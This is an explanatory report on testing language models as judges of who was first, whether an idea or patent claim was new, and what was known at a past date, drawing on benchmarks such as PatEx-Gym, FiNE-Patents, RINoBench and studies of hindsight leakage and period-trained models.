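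The next step is to ask for every claimant instead of the winner. A suitable prompt is "List every person, workshop or place with a documented claim to have printed with movable type before 1500. For each, give the material of the type, the date and the earliest source." The prompt includes "workshop or place" because asking only for a person could miss the Korean claim. Guey and colleagues found that Korea commemorates a book, the *Jikji*, and the city of Cheongju, where its printers worked, more than any individual.

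The tester has to look up every source the model gives. In Naser's audit, between 11.4% and 56.8% of a model's references did not match a real publication closely enough to be confirmed. Many of these were garbled versions of real papers, so a failed search for the exact title does not prove that the source is invented.

An evaluator can then ask about the claimants in pairs, in both orders, such as "Who printed with movable type first, Bi Sheng or Gutenberg?" and "Who printed with movable type first, Gutenberg or Bi Sheng?" Three claimants make three pairs, so six questions. A model whose choice changes with the order has no stable answer for that pair. If the choice stays the same, the order didn't determine it, but the claimants' fame still might have.

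Repeating the open request in the claimants' languages, here Chinese, Korean and German as well as English, can turn up claimants who appear in only one language. Pooling the names from all the answers is better than taking a vote, which would discard those claimants. Pooling is also better when asking several models. Naser found that 95.6% of references given by three or more models were real, so agreement is good evidence that a source exists. It is much weaker evidence that someone was first, since the models may all have learned the same popular story.

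Finally, compare the dates outside the model. For movable type, the records look like this:

| Claim | Candidate | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movable type of any material | Bi Sheng, China (baked clay) | 1040s | An account by the scholar Shen Kuo, written about 1088 |
| Oldest surviving book printed with movable metal type | The *Jikji*, Korea | 1377 | The book itself, which states when and where it was printed |
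| Printing with metal type and a press in Europe | Johannes Gutenberg, Mainz | By 1455 | Surviving Bibles, and a letter of March 1455 that describes them |

Under the chosen definition, Bi Sheng was first, about three centuries before the *Jikji* and four before Gutenberg. A tester who accepts only surviving prints would have to reject this claim, because it rests on Shen Kuo's account. The definition also matters for metal type. Korean texts mention books printed with it in the 13th century, but none of those books survive, so 1377 is the date of the oldest surviving example rather than the first use.

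Many records give a range of dates instead of a single day. One claim is clearly earlier than another only if its latest possible date falls before the other's earliest possible date. Bi Sheng's claim, dated to the 1040s, is clearly earlier than one dated to 1377. Bell and Gray filed on the same day, so they should be recorded as a tie if the record gives only the day. The answer should also say "first documented" instead of "first".

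To test the model rather than settle the history, the tester should separately score the claimants it lists, the dates it gives and its final choice. A model that answers "Gutenberg" may not have recalled Bi Sheng, may have dated him wrongly, or may have thought the question was about the printing press. Better wording can be expected to fix only the last of these problems.

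## Judging whether an idea was new

Judging whether an idea was new on a given date means comparing it with the prior art, which is everything relevant made public before that date, including work that hardly anyone remembers. This is a much wider comparison than deciding who was first among a few claimants. Developers now use models to compare ideas with prior art in patent work and in systems that generate research ideas, where a judge picks out the ideas that seem original.

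### How the comparison works

Patent offices have the most exact procedure. A patent claim is a single sentence that defines an invention as a combination of features. An examiner splits the claim into those features and looks for them in one earlier document at a time. The claim is new unless a single document discloses every feature, so it can be new even if several documents together disclose them all. Whether combining the features would have been obvious is a separate question, called inventive step in Europe and non-obviousness in the United States.

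*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 510 patent tasks from the patent-search company PatSnap, requires a model searching for prior art to use only verified records published "strictly before" the cutoff date. Documents from the same day and private notebooks don't count, although a notebook may help to show who had the idea first.

For example, a made-up claim with a cutoff date of 10 March 2015 describes a bicycle lamp that charges from pedalling, brightens when the rider brakes and sends its position to a phone.

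| Document | Published | Charges from pedalling | Brightens on braking | Sends position to phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | 2009 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product manual | 2012 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trade-fair catalogue | 2 March 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magazine article | 10 March 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge that finds everything except the catalogue will answer "new", because the patent and the manual each lack a feature and the article appeared on the cutoff date itself. The catalogue has all three features and came out eight days before the cutoff, so the correct answer is "not new".

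The judge can also find the catalogue and still answer "new", for example by failing to see that "live location sharing" means sending a position to a phone. Better search helps only if the judge missed the prior art, not if it misjudged what it found. Getting a source's date wrong is also a misjudgment. If the judge dated the magazine article to 9 March, it would wrongly count the article against the claim.

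Missing a document can only make an idea look newer than it was, while misjudging one can cause an error in either direction. So if a judge often answers "not new" about ideas that were new, missed documents are not the cause.

A tester can tell the two failures apart by giving the judge the decisive document and seeing whether the verdict changes. The tester can also check whether the judge finds the document when made to search a collection known to contain it.

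### How often models miss the prior art

*Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with PatEx-Gym, a test built on 1,000 US patent applications. For each application, models searched a collection of about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers, restricted to documents from before the filing date. The researchers checked that the collection contained every document the examiner cited, so the models could have found all of them. The table shows the average share of those documents that reached each stage, and how often the model's final decision matched the examiner's.

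| Model | In search results | Opened | Used in the report | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 69.7% |

Claude Opus 5 missed cited documents mostly at the search stage. More than half of the cited documents never appeared in its search results. It didn't open about a quarter of those that did appear, so it saw only basic details such as their titles and abstracts. It used roughly nine in ten of the documents it opened.

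The models scored much better on their decisions than on their searches. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest decision accuracy of the models tested, although it used fewer than a fifth of the examiner's documents. A model may have found other documents that served equally well, or rejected the application on grounds unrelated to prior art. US examiners also reject most applications at first, so a model that leans towards rejection will often be right. A correct decision is therefore weak evidence that a model found the prior art.

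PatentAgentBench includes 80 novelty searches, in which models look for documents that examiners at several patent offices had marked as highly relevant when taken alone. Hu and colleagues ran seven models in up to four harnesses (software that manages a model's tool calls). The best combination, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, found 42.3% of these documents in its first 100 results, counting versions of one patent from different countries as one document. The same model found 12.1% in another harness, Hermes.

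In one case, the invention recognised faces by radar. GLM-5.3 found all five relevant documents, while Kimi K3 searched for hand gestures and found none.

These recall figures may overstate how often verdicts are wrong, because one decisive document is enough to show that a claim is not new. GLM-5.3 in Codex found at least one reference document in 86.3% of cases, but 20 of the 27 combinations did so in fewer than half.

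### How often models misjudge a document they have

*Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge novelty without having to search for earlier documents. Its data set, FiNE-Patents, pairs each of 3,658 claims from European patent applications with the closest earlier document that the examiner cited. Half of the claims are originals that the examiner rejected as not new, and half are the amended versions that the patent office later granted. A model had to find the relevant passages in the earlier document, decide which of the claim's features the document disclosed, and say whether the claim was new.

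The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged 69.1% of the claims correctly, or 70.7% when the researchers combined several runs, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, scored 61.4% with the earlier document and 53.7% without it, so the document helped, but not much. Giving it the passages the examiner had cited didn't improve its accuracy, so its main difficulty was evidently deciding what the passages meant for the claim.

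Having Qwen3.5-397B examine each feature separately made it better at picking out the new features, raising its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 44.7 to 59.7 out of 100. But its accuracy on whole claims fell from 69.1% to 63.3%.

When a judge checks a claim feature by feature, small errors add up, as they do in ordering long lists of events. The average claim has about six features, so a judge that recognises each disclosed feature 95% of the time would wrongly call about 26% of fully disclosed claims new, if its errors are independent. This may partly explain why Qwen3-30B called 88.5% of claims new with this method, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-397B called only 30.2% new with the same method.

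Qwen3-30B's share fell to 3.2% in a version without reasoning. About half the claims were new, so whether a model leans towards "new" or "not new" in this test depends on the model and the set-up. Evaluators should report this lean alongside accuracy.

Knappich and colleagues also trained a small text classifier on the claims alone, without any prior art, and it reached 75.2%, better than all of these models. It probably relied on the style of amended claims, which more often contain narrowing phrases such as "characterized" and "in that the". The language models did not seem to rely on such cues. Anyone who builds a novelty test should run it once without the prior art. If the score stays high, something other than novelty is driving it.

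The two failures compound. If a single document shows that a claim is not new, a judge that finds the document half the time and recognises its significance two thirds of the time will catch the problem in only one case in three. The best models achieved roughly those rates in PatEx-Gym and FiNE-Patents, though the models and patents were different.

### Scores for research ideas

Research has no one-document rule. A new combination of known parts can count as a new idea, and reviewers differ on how much change is enough. Tests in this area therefore use experts' opinions as the reference answer.

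*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, March 2026) introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed about novelty, and converted the reviewers' scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Each judge received an idea and the titles and abstracts of related work, 25 on average. They dropped ideas if the reviewers' reasons did not follow from this material. RINoBench therefore tests how well a judge assesses an idea against prior art it is given, not whether it would miss that prior art on its own.

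Seven models scored 277 of the ideas. None gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that deserved it, and most of their scores were 3s and 4s. GPT-5 did best, with an average F1 of 17.2 out of 100 across the five possible scores.

That result is worse than it sounds, because a judge that picked scores at random would average about 18.5, given how many test ideas fall in each class. GPT-5's scores also differed from the reviewers' by 0.93 points on average, whereas always answering 3 would give a difference of 0.86. Yet GPT-5's written justifications covered about 90% of the known elements that the reviewers pointed out, so someone who read only the justifications would think it a far better judge than it was.

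*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, August 2026) reported the same drift toward middle scores. Five of its six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, got no 1s or 5s right. The two studies use the same data and share an author, so this result extends the first finding to newer models but does not independently confirm it.

The researchers think the models reach a clearer judgment while reasoning but then output a safe score. To recover that judgment, they trained a simple classifier to read the score from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. The best average F1 was 25.2, with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This is a real gain but still close to chance, and the method requires access to a model's internals. The classifier may also have learned how often reviewers give each score, which would improve its results regardless of the model's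 judgment.

### Questions written by models

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, June 2026) found that judges also treat human and model-written ideas differently, which a drift to the middle would not explain. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own.

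For 50 cases, two experts and two judge models compared the authors' question with the best of five questions from GPT-5.5 and decided which was less obvious.

| Who compared them | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

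The experts found many of the model's questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. They agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and with the judges in 22% to 40%.

Taking the best of GPT-5.5's five questions gives it an advantage. If a judge scored all six questions at random, without ties, one of those five would score highest 83% of the time. The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The experts' preference for the authors' questions is more convincing, because the selection favored GPT-5.5. The comparison covered only non-obviousness, so it does not show whether the judges would notice that somebody had already asked a question.

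### Why the findings conflict

When the judges in RQ-Bench scored questions one at a time for originality, they rated GPT-5.5's best questions near the top of the scale. The average was 2.67 out of 3 with one judge and 2.91 with the other.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues offer a likely reason for such conflicts. They collected ICLR 2026 submissions whose originality reviewers had clearly praised or disputed. For each praised submission, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an idea in a single attempt, and assumed that the model's idea was the less novel of the two. A computer science professor checked 30 of these pairs without knowing the source of each idea, and preferred the human one every time.

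One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the researchers deleted that sentence and simply asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points to below 50%, with ties counted as failures. The changed verdicts show that the judge made errors even if the researchers' assumption about the model-written ideas is wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

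The same change of prompt could help one judge and hurt another, so a tendency measured with one prompt and scale may disappear with another. The judges in RINoBench hardly ever recognised an idea as "not novel". But when Sternlicht and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict and warned against crediting trivial changes, Claude Opus 4.6 separated human-written from model-written ideas with an average F1 of 88.9. It could not have reached that score without often answering "not novel".

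The threshold also differed, since RINoBench's lowest score means every aspect of an idea already exists, while a "not novel" verdict here meant the idea fell short of a leading conference's standard.

Side-by-side comparison was not a safe remedy in either of the two studies that used model-written ideas. In RQ-Bench, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases with separate scoring and 49.1% with side-by-side scoring. Sternlicht and colleagues found that judges comparing pairs generally did worse when one of the ideas came from a model. Evaluators who want to rank idea generators should run the judge with several reasonable prompts and report how many verdicts change.

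### When related papers mislead a judge

Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five abstracts of related papers per idea, which should reduce the number of documents they miss. Accuracy rose by at most 16 points, and some judges showed no clear gain. They then read ten cases in which a judge changed a correct verdict to a wrong one because of the added papers.

In one case, the judge had rightly accepted an idea that combined two concepts. After seeing papers about each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients", which in patent terms is a judgment about obviousness rather than novelty.

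In another case, the judge first correctly described an idea as a mix of known components. When given five abstracts from a search, it concluded that the idea seemed new compared with the work provided. The search results led it to abandon its earlier, correct description because it treated the five abstracts as if they were all the prior art.

More searching did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6, a newer model, could search the web without limit for papers from before the submission deadline, but it scored 78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. The judges were different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

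### Whether dates and fame play a part

Most of these results reflect a general weakness in judging novelty. In FiNE-Patents and RINoBench, the judge has the relevant text in its prompt, so a training cutoff or an obscure source can explain little of its error. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, different prompt wording changed the verdicts even though the ideas stayed the same.

The search results are more relevant to the effects of a document's date and fame, but neither PatEx-Gym nor PatentAgentBench breaks down the missed documents by age or popularity. None of the seven studies measures whether judges miss prior art more often when it is obscure or dates from after their training cutoff.

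Such an effect is possible in two of the studies. All six of Sternlicht and colleagues' main judges had training cutoffs before the ICLR 2026 deadline, so they could not have learned the ideas from the submissions. But this also meant that a judge without search had no information about prior work that appeared between its cutoff and the deadline. The researchers do not report how many errors this caused.

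The papers in RQ-Bench date from January 2025 to April 2026 and were among the most cited in their fields. A judge that had seen some of them in training might rate the authors' questions as less original because they were familiar. This would be a form of hindsight leakage, the use of later knowledge in a judgment about an earlier date. It could explain part of the gap between judges and experts, but nobody has tested it on this data.

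Indirect evidence suggests that models are more likely to recognize earlier work if it is famous. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models recalled rare facts less reliably than popular ones, and in Liu and colleagues' study, they cited famous papers more than human authors did. Search should help because it can find text the model has never seen, but the model still chooses the search terms and which results to open, and familiarity could influence both choices.

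A direct test would use ideas that are each not new because of a single earlier document. The tester would sort these documents by number of citations and by whether they appeared before or after the judge's effective cutoff. The judge would assess each idea three times, once from stored knowledge, once with search, and once with the document in the prompt. Suppose the judge correctly rejects 60% of the ideas with a highly cited predecessor and 30% of those with a rarely cited one when it uses stored knowledge, but 70% of both when it has the document. The gap between the two groups would then come from missing the rarely cited documents, not from misjudging them.

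Sternlicht and colleagues describe a benchmark by Liu and Zhai (2026) that alters the pool of prior work, for example by adding the paper under assessment or removing the papers it cites, and checks whether the novelty score changes as it should. A tester could extend this method by removing one famous document from the pool, then one obscure document equally close to the idea, and comparing how much the score changes.

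## Holding a model to what was known at a past date

An AI judge deciding whether an idea from 2015 was new has usually been trained on ten more years of text, some of it about that idea. If the idea caught on, the judge may find it obvious, or may overrate it because it is known to have worked. Both errors are forms of hindsight leakage, which papers also call temporal leakage or lookahead bias. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares it to hindsight bias in people, who find an event more predictable once they know it happened.

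### How much hindsight helps with past forecasts

Researchers can use forecasts to measure hindsight, because each forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 were settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest after all the cutoffs.

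The paper uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a model gives and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the earlier questions were hardly easier. The paper labels the models' scores as results with a cutoff instruction, but they fit its other figures only if they are results without one.

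Two models with different cutoffs show the same effect. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covers most or all of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

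The easiest remedy is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing from after a given date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. One of the paper's two prompts told the model to use only what was public before a certain year, gave 31 December of the previous year as the end of its memory, and asked for an answer without explanation.

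| What the model had to set aside | Questions | Example and cutoff | Expected answer | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changed fact | 675 | May women compete in Olympic shooting? (1956) | No | 82.5% |
| A new word or meaning | 303 | What does "deepfake" mean? (2018) | No clear definition | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | 689 | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

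The scoring behind these averages was lenient. For facts and consequences, the researchers counted a success whenever the instruction changed the model's answer. For word meanings, the new answer only had to be closer to the old meaning than the first answer was, so a random change would succeed about half the time. At least one reference answer also looks wrong. It treats Greenland as a member of the European Economic Community unless the cutoff is 1970, but Greenland left in 1985.

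The Olympic question is hard because nothing in it points to a later event. The organisers planned the Games for 2020 and postponed them to 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A model answering as of 2018 has to identify the 2021 date as a result of the pandemic, disregard both, and work out 2020 from the four-year cycle. For a changed fact, the model only needs the date of the change.

Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these questions. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% of them, compared with 15.2% for the closely related DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3 reached 47.8%.

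Judging whether an idea was new at a past date is probably closer to the Olympic question than to the plain facts, because a later product can make the idea seem familiar to a judge even if the judge never mentions that product.

Li and colleagues found this kind of hidden influence in forecasts. When they told their models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, the gap between the earlier and later questions shrank by only 48%. An automated check found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning, yet these models kept a larger gap than the other models (0.097 against 0.067). So reading a judge's reasons is not enough to rule out hindsight.

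The two studies can both be right about reasoning models. Gao and colleagues counted changed answers, and a model can pick the option that fits the cutoff and still skew its probability estimates towards the true outcome.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers attribute the weaker result to heavy news coverage. If the same is true of ideas, hindsight will be hardest to suppress for those that became famous.

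One task in ExAnte comes closest to testing whether models can judge what was new at a past date. Liu and colleagues asked three models to list notable papers in a field as of a given date, such as deep learning on 1 July 2014. With every prompt they tried, at least 38% of the real papers listed came out after the date. GPT-4o's rate was 82% when the prompt only set the date and 86% when it also warned against using later information.

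Dating errors probably explain some of this. The prompts asked for papers from the same year as the cutoff, so a model that could place a paper in the right year but not the right month would often list papers published after the cutoff. The models are also from 2024.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* reports less leakage with the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than with "Assume today is May 1, 2009". It also reports less leakage when the instruction comes before the question.

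### Adding recall steps, self-checks or training

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* adds two steps to Gao and colleagues' prompt. In self-recall, the model first states its cutoff in one sentence. In question-recall, it briefly states what was known about the subject by then, with years. The table shows how often models chose the correct answer on the questions about consequences.

| Model | Cutoff instruction only | Plus "think step by step" | Plus both recall steps |
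|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

These scores are not comparable with the 19.2% above, because the researchers kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning hurt GPT-4o by bringing up later facts, which the model then used. On plain facts, the recall steps raised GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 74.3% but slightly lowered GPT-OSS-120B's.

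In another of their tests, Llama 3.3 70B was given a cutoff date up to nine years before a war, battle or other event and had to say whether the event had ever occurred. The recall steps raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that gave that answer every time would score 100%. Some of the gain may just come from the model answering "no" more often.

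Asking a model to check its own answer reduces leakage much more for some models than for others. On ExAnte's lists of papers, a self-check cut leakage from 66% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 78% to 39% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 82% to 81% for GPT-4o.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* trains the model instead. A stronger model reads a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, identifies any facts from after the cutoff, and gives a verdict. The smaller model learns to write such critiques, then answers new questions without writing one first.

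The paper measures leakage in two ways. When a model is asked when an unexpected event happened, leakage is the share of answers that give the true date even though the event came after the cutoff. When a model is asked for facts about a Wikipedia subject, leakage is the share of stated facts that became known only after the cutoff.

| Model | Leaked dates | Leaked Wikipedia facts | Accuracy of Wikipedia facts |
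|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.25% | 13.28% | 81.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.50% | 16.86% | 81.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.00% | 15.75% | 79.82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after critique training | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |

The paper's main result for the Qwen model, a drop in leakage of 41.89 percentage points, is the average of a 76-point drop on dates and a drop of about 8 points on Wikipedia facts. The Wikipedia result is the better guide for a judge, because that task requires the model to write something, whereas a model could avoid all leakage on dates by declining every question. On the Wikipedia task, the trained model leaked about as much as GPT-5.4 did without special training. Critiques of factual accuracy alone left leakage at 22.01%, so the gain seems to come from learning about dates.

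The date questions build on those in ExAnte, and the example printed in that paper is wrong. It sets the current date to 28 January 2012 and treats the date of the Costa Concordia shipwreck as unknowable, although the ship had run aground on 13 January.

Leakage was worst when the cutoff was close to the event. GPT-5.4 revealed 49.60% of dates with a cutoff one day before the event and 7.19% with a cutoff 30 days before. This is a problem for patent work, where a single day can decide whether a document counts as prior art.

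Anyone who uses recall steps or critique training should also ask the model questions that people could already answer before the cutoff. If the model starts declining those too, it has become more reluctant to answer rather than better at separating earlier knowledge from later knowledge.

### Training only on text from before the date

A model trained only on text from before a date should have no later knowledge to suppress. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several such families, including TiMaGPT (twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022) and Ranke-4B (cutoffs from 1913 to 1946). Talkie 1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931.

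*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie with current models on 866 questions built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question named a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. The models wrote free-form answers. A Claude model judged their content against the original text and other reference answers, and separate classifiers judged their style.

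| Model | Knowledge | Writing in context | Authentic style | Dating error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, chat version | 22.6 | 32.9 | 32.1 | +12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 | +79.1 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 62.7 | 53.8 | 88.4 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 68.0 | 28.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 | 23.7 | +4.0 |

The first three scores are out of 100. A positive dating error means the answer sounds too modern for its target year. Talkie's error may come from having more training text from the end of its period. A model trained on text from a whole century doesn't automatically learn how the decades differ.

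The researchers also tested open models by comparing the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers, and Talkie did better on this test than when it had to write its answers. Its base version gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on 44.0% of the knowledge questions, compared with 34.1% for a model of the same size trained on web text. Talkie's poor written answers are therefore probably due in part to weak chat training. The test didn't include GPT-5.4 or GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show that Talkie would beat them.

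Of the 234 knowledge questions, 62 test whether a model declines to answer when the answer was not known at the time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.1 over all 234, so it must have averaged at least 85 on those 62. The newest models can evidently decline such questions, but their judgments may still be affected by hindsight.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books of 1905–1914. A classifier dated most of the continuations to the 21st century, even when the prompt included 20 examples of period prose. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on period passages brought the classifier's dates close to those of the real books, as did training a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. Imitating period style has become much easier since that study.

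Expert readers were better at spotting the real text. Given one real passage and three model answers, they picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. GPT-1914 wasn't part of that test, and its prose was less coherent. For example, one of its continuations called for an exposure that "must not exceed one second at least". Fine-tuning on about 200 passages cost $29.50, while training GPT-1914 would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates.

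By 2026, GPT-5.4 could match a target year's style from a prompt alone, although the newest models still overdo it, for example by using too many "thees" and "thous". Matching style is therefore no longer a strong reason to train a period model, but preventing leaks of later knowledge may be.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of period models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Even when answers with the wrong year counted, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. Some models also showed almost no knowledge of events before their cutoff, so their low leakage means little. Talkie's chat version is the most informative case because it showed knowledge of 53.3% of earlier events but only 0.9% of later ones.

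The remaining leaks come partly from wrong dates in library records. Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 despite its 1913 cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced this to a long-running series that the catalogue dated by its first year. Talkie has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its developers also used Claude models in its chat training and acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period.

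In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on web text in date order and saved a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven standard tests, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has no date restriction. The gap was 4 points on everyday situations but 27 on easy school science. After further training, the model averaged 31.3% on a test of following simple instructions such as length limits, which is far too low for a judge that has to apply grading rules.

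Such models may be more useful for measuring hindsight. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares two models from the same family on an investment task, one trained only on earlier text and the other trained on text through 2024. The Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.20 with the earlier model and 3.65 with the later one. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing a dated model with an ordinary one of similar size. This comparison is easier to arrange but less precise, because the ordinary model may just be better at the task.

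### Choosing a method for a judge of past novelty

| Method | Leakage | Ability | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted cutoff | Often large and hard to see | The judge's full ability | Almost nothing | Comparing an idea with supplied documents |
| Recall steps or self-check | Lower in some tests | Mostly unchanged, but may decline more | Slightly longer answers or a second request | The same, when the cutoff alone fails |
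| Critique training | Very low on dates, moderate in open answers | That of a model the tester can train | Critiques and a training run | Flagging later facts in a judge's reasons |
| Training on period text only | Close to zero, apart from misdated text | Weak | High, unless a suitable model exists | A control for measuring hindsight |

The choice depends mainly on what the verdict is based on. If the judge in a patent-style novelty check has the documents and must cite a passage for each feature, hindsight can have little effect on the result, so an explicit cutoff date at the start of the prompt is a reasonable choice.

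Whether an idea was obvious depends much more on the judge's sense of the field, which a prompt can't reliably set back to an earlier date. For an idea from the past year or two, the safest judge is a capable model whose effective cutoff predates the idea, supplied with any prior art published between that cutoff and the idea's appearance. For older ideas, most models with early enough cutoffs are too weak, so the tester has to use a stronger model and estimate how much hindsight affects its judgments.

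None of these studies asked models whether an idea was new at a past date, so their ability to judge this needs its own test. A tester could collect ideas that reviewers at the time rated as equally new, half of which later became famous. Suppose an AI judge, prompted to use only what was known at that time, calls 40% of the famous ideas obvious but only 20% of the forgotten ones. That gap would suggest hindsight. But if a model trained only on text from before that time shows the same gap, the two groups probably differed from the start.

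## Grading answers when the judge, the reference and the world disagree

India has overtaken China as the most populous country, but a judge can still mark the answer "India" wrong in three situations. The judge may have no reference answer and have learned only the old ranking. It may have the reference answer "India" and override it. Or the reference answer may be out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SelfAware, a 2023 set of test questions whose reference answer for the most populous country is still "China". A better judge can fix the first two problems but not the third.

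### A judge with old knowledge and no reference

Tests of whether a cited paper exists provide the most direct measurements of false denial by judges. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave 12 models bibliographic records, some genuine and some with invented or altered details, and asked them to label each record valid, hallucinated or uncertain without search. The table shows how often nine of the models called a genuine record hallucinated, excluding "uncertain" verdicts.

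| Judge | Training cutoff | Genuine papers from 2021–2023 rejected | Genuine papers from 2024–2025 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
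| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Large | Mid-2025 or earlier | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |

A judge could have rejected a paper because it treated a detail such as the venue as wrong, without denying that the paper exists. Still, the rise in rejections for newer papers is hard to explain without the cutoff. GPT-5.1 rejected 56.2% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. Many of the 2024 papers came out before its cutoff, and it probably rejected some of them because training data has little coverage of the last months before a cutoff.

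A late cutoff is not enough to prevent false denials. Qwen3-235B's reported cutoff is later than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it rejected more than three times as many of the newer papers.

A model that doesn't know a paper may still accept that it exists. Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 genuine papers from 2024–2025 and asked who wrote them. Opus 4.7 could name the authors for only 29%, but it accepted 84% of the rest as real. GPT-5.1 could not name the authors for any, and it rejected 92% of the papers. Naming authors is harder than recognising a title, so Opus may have had some memory of more papers than this test shows.

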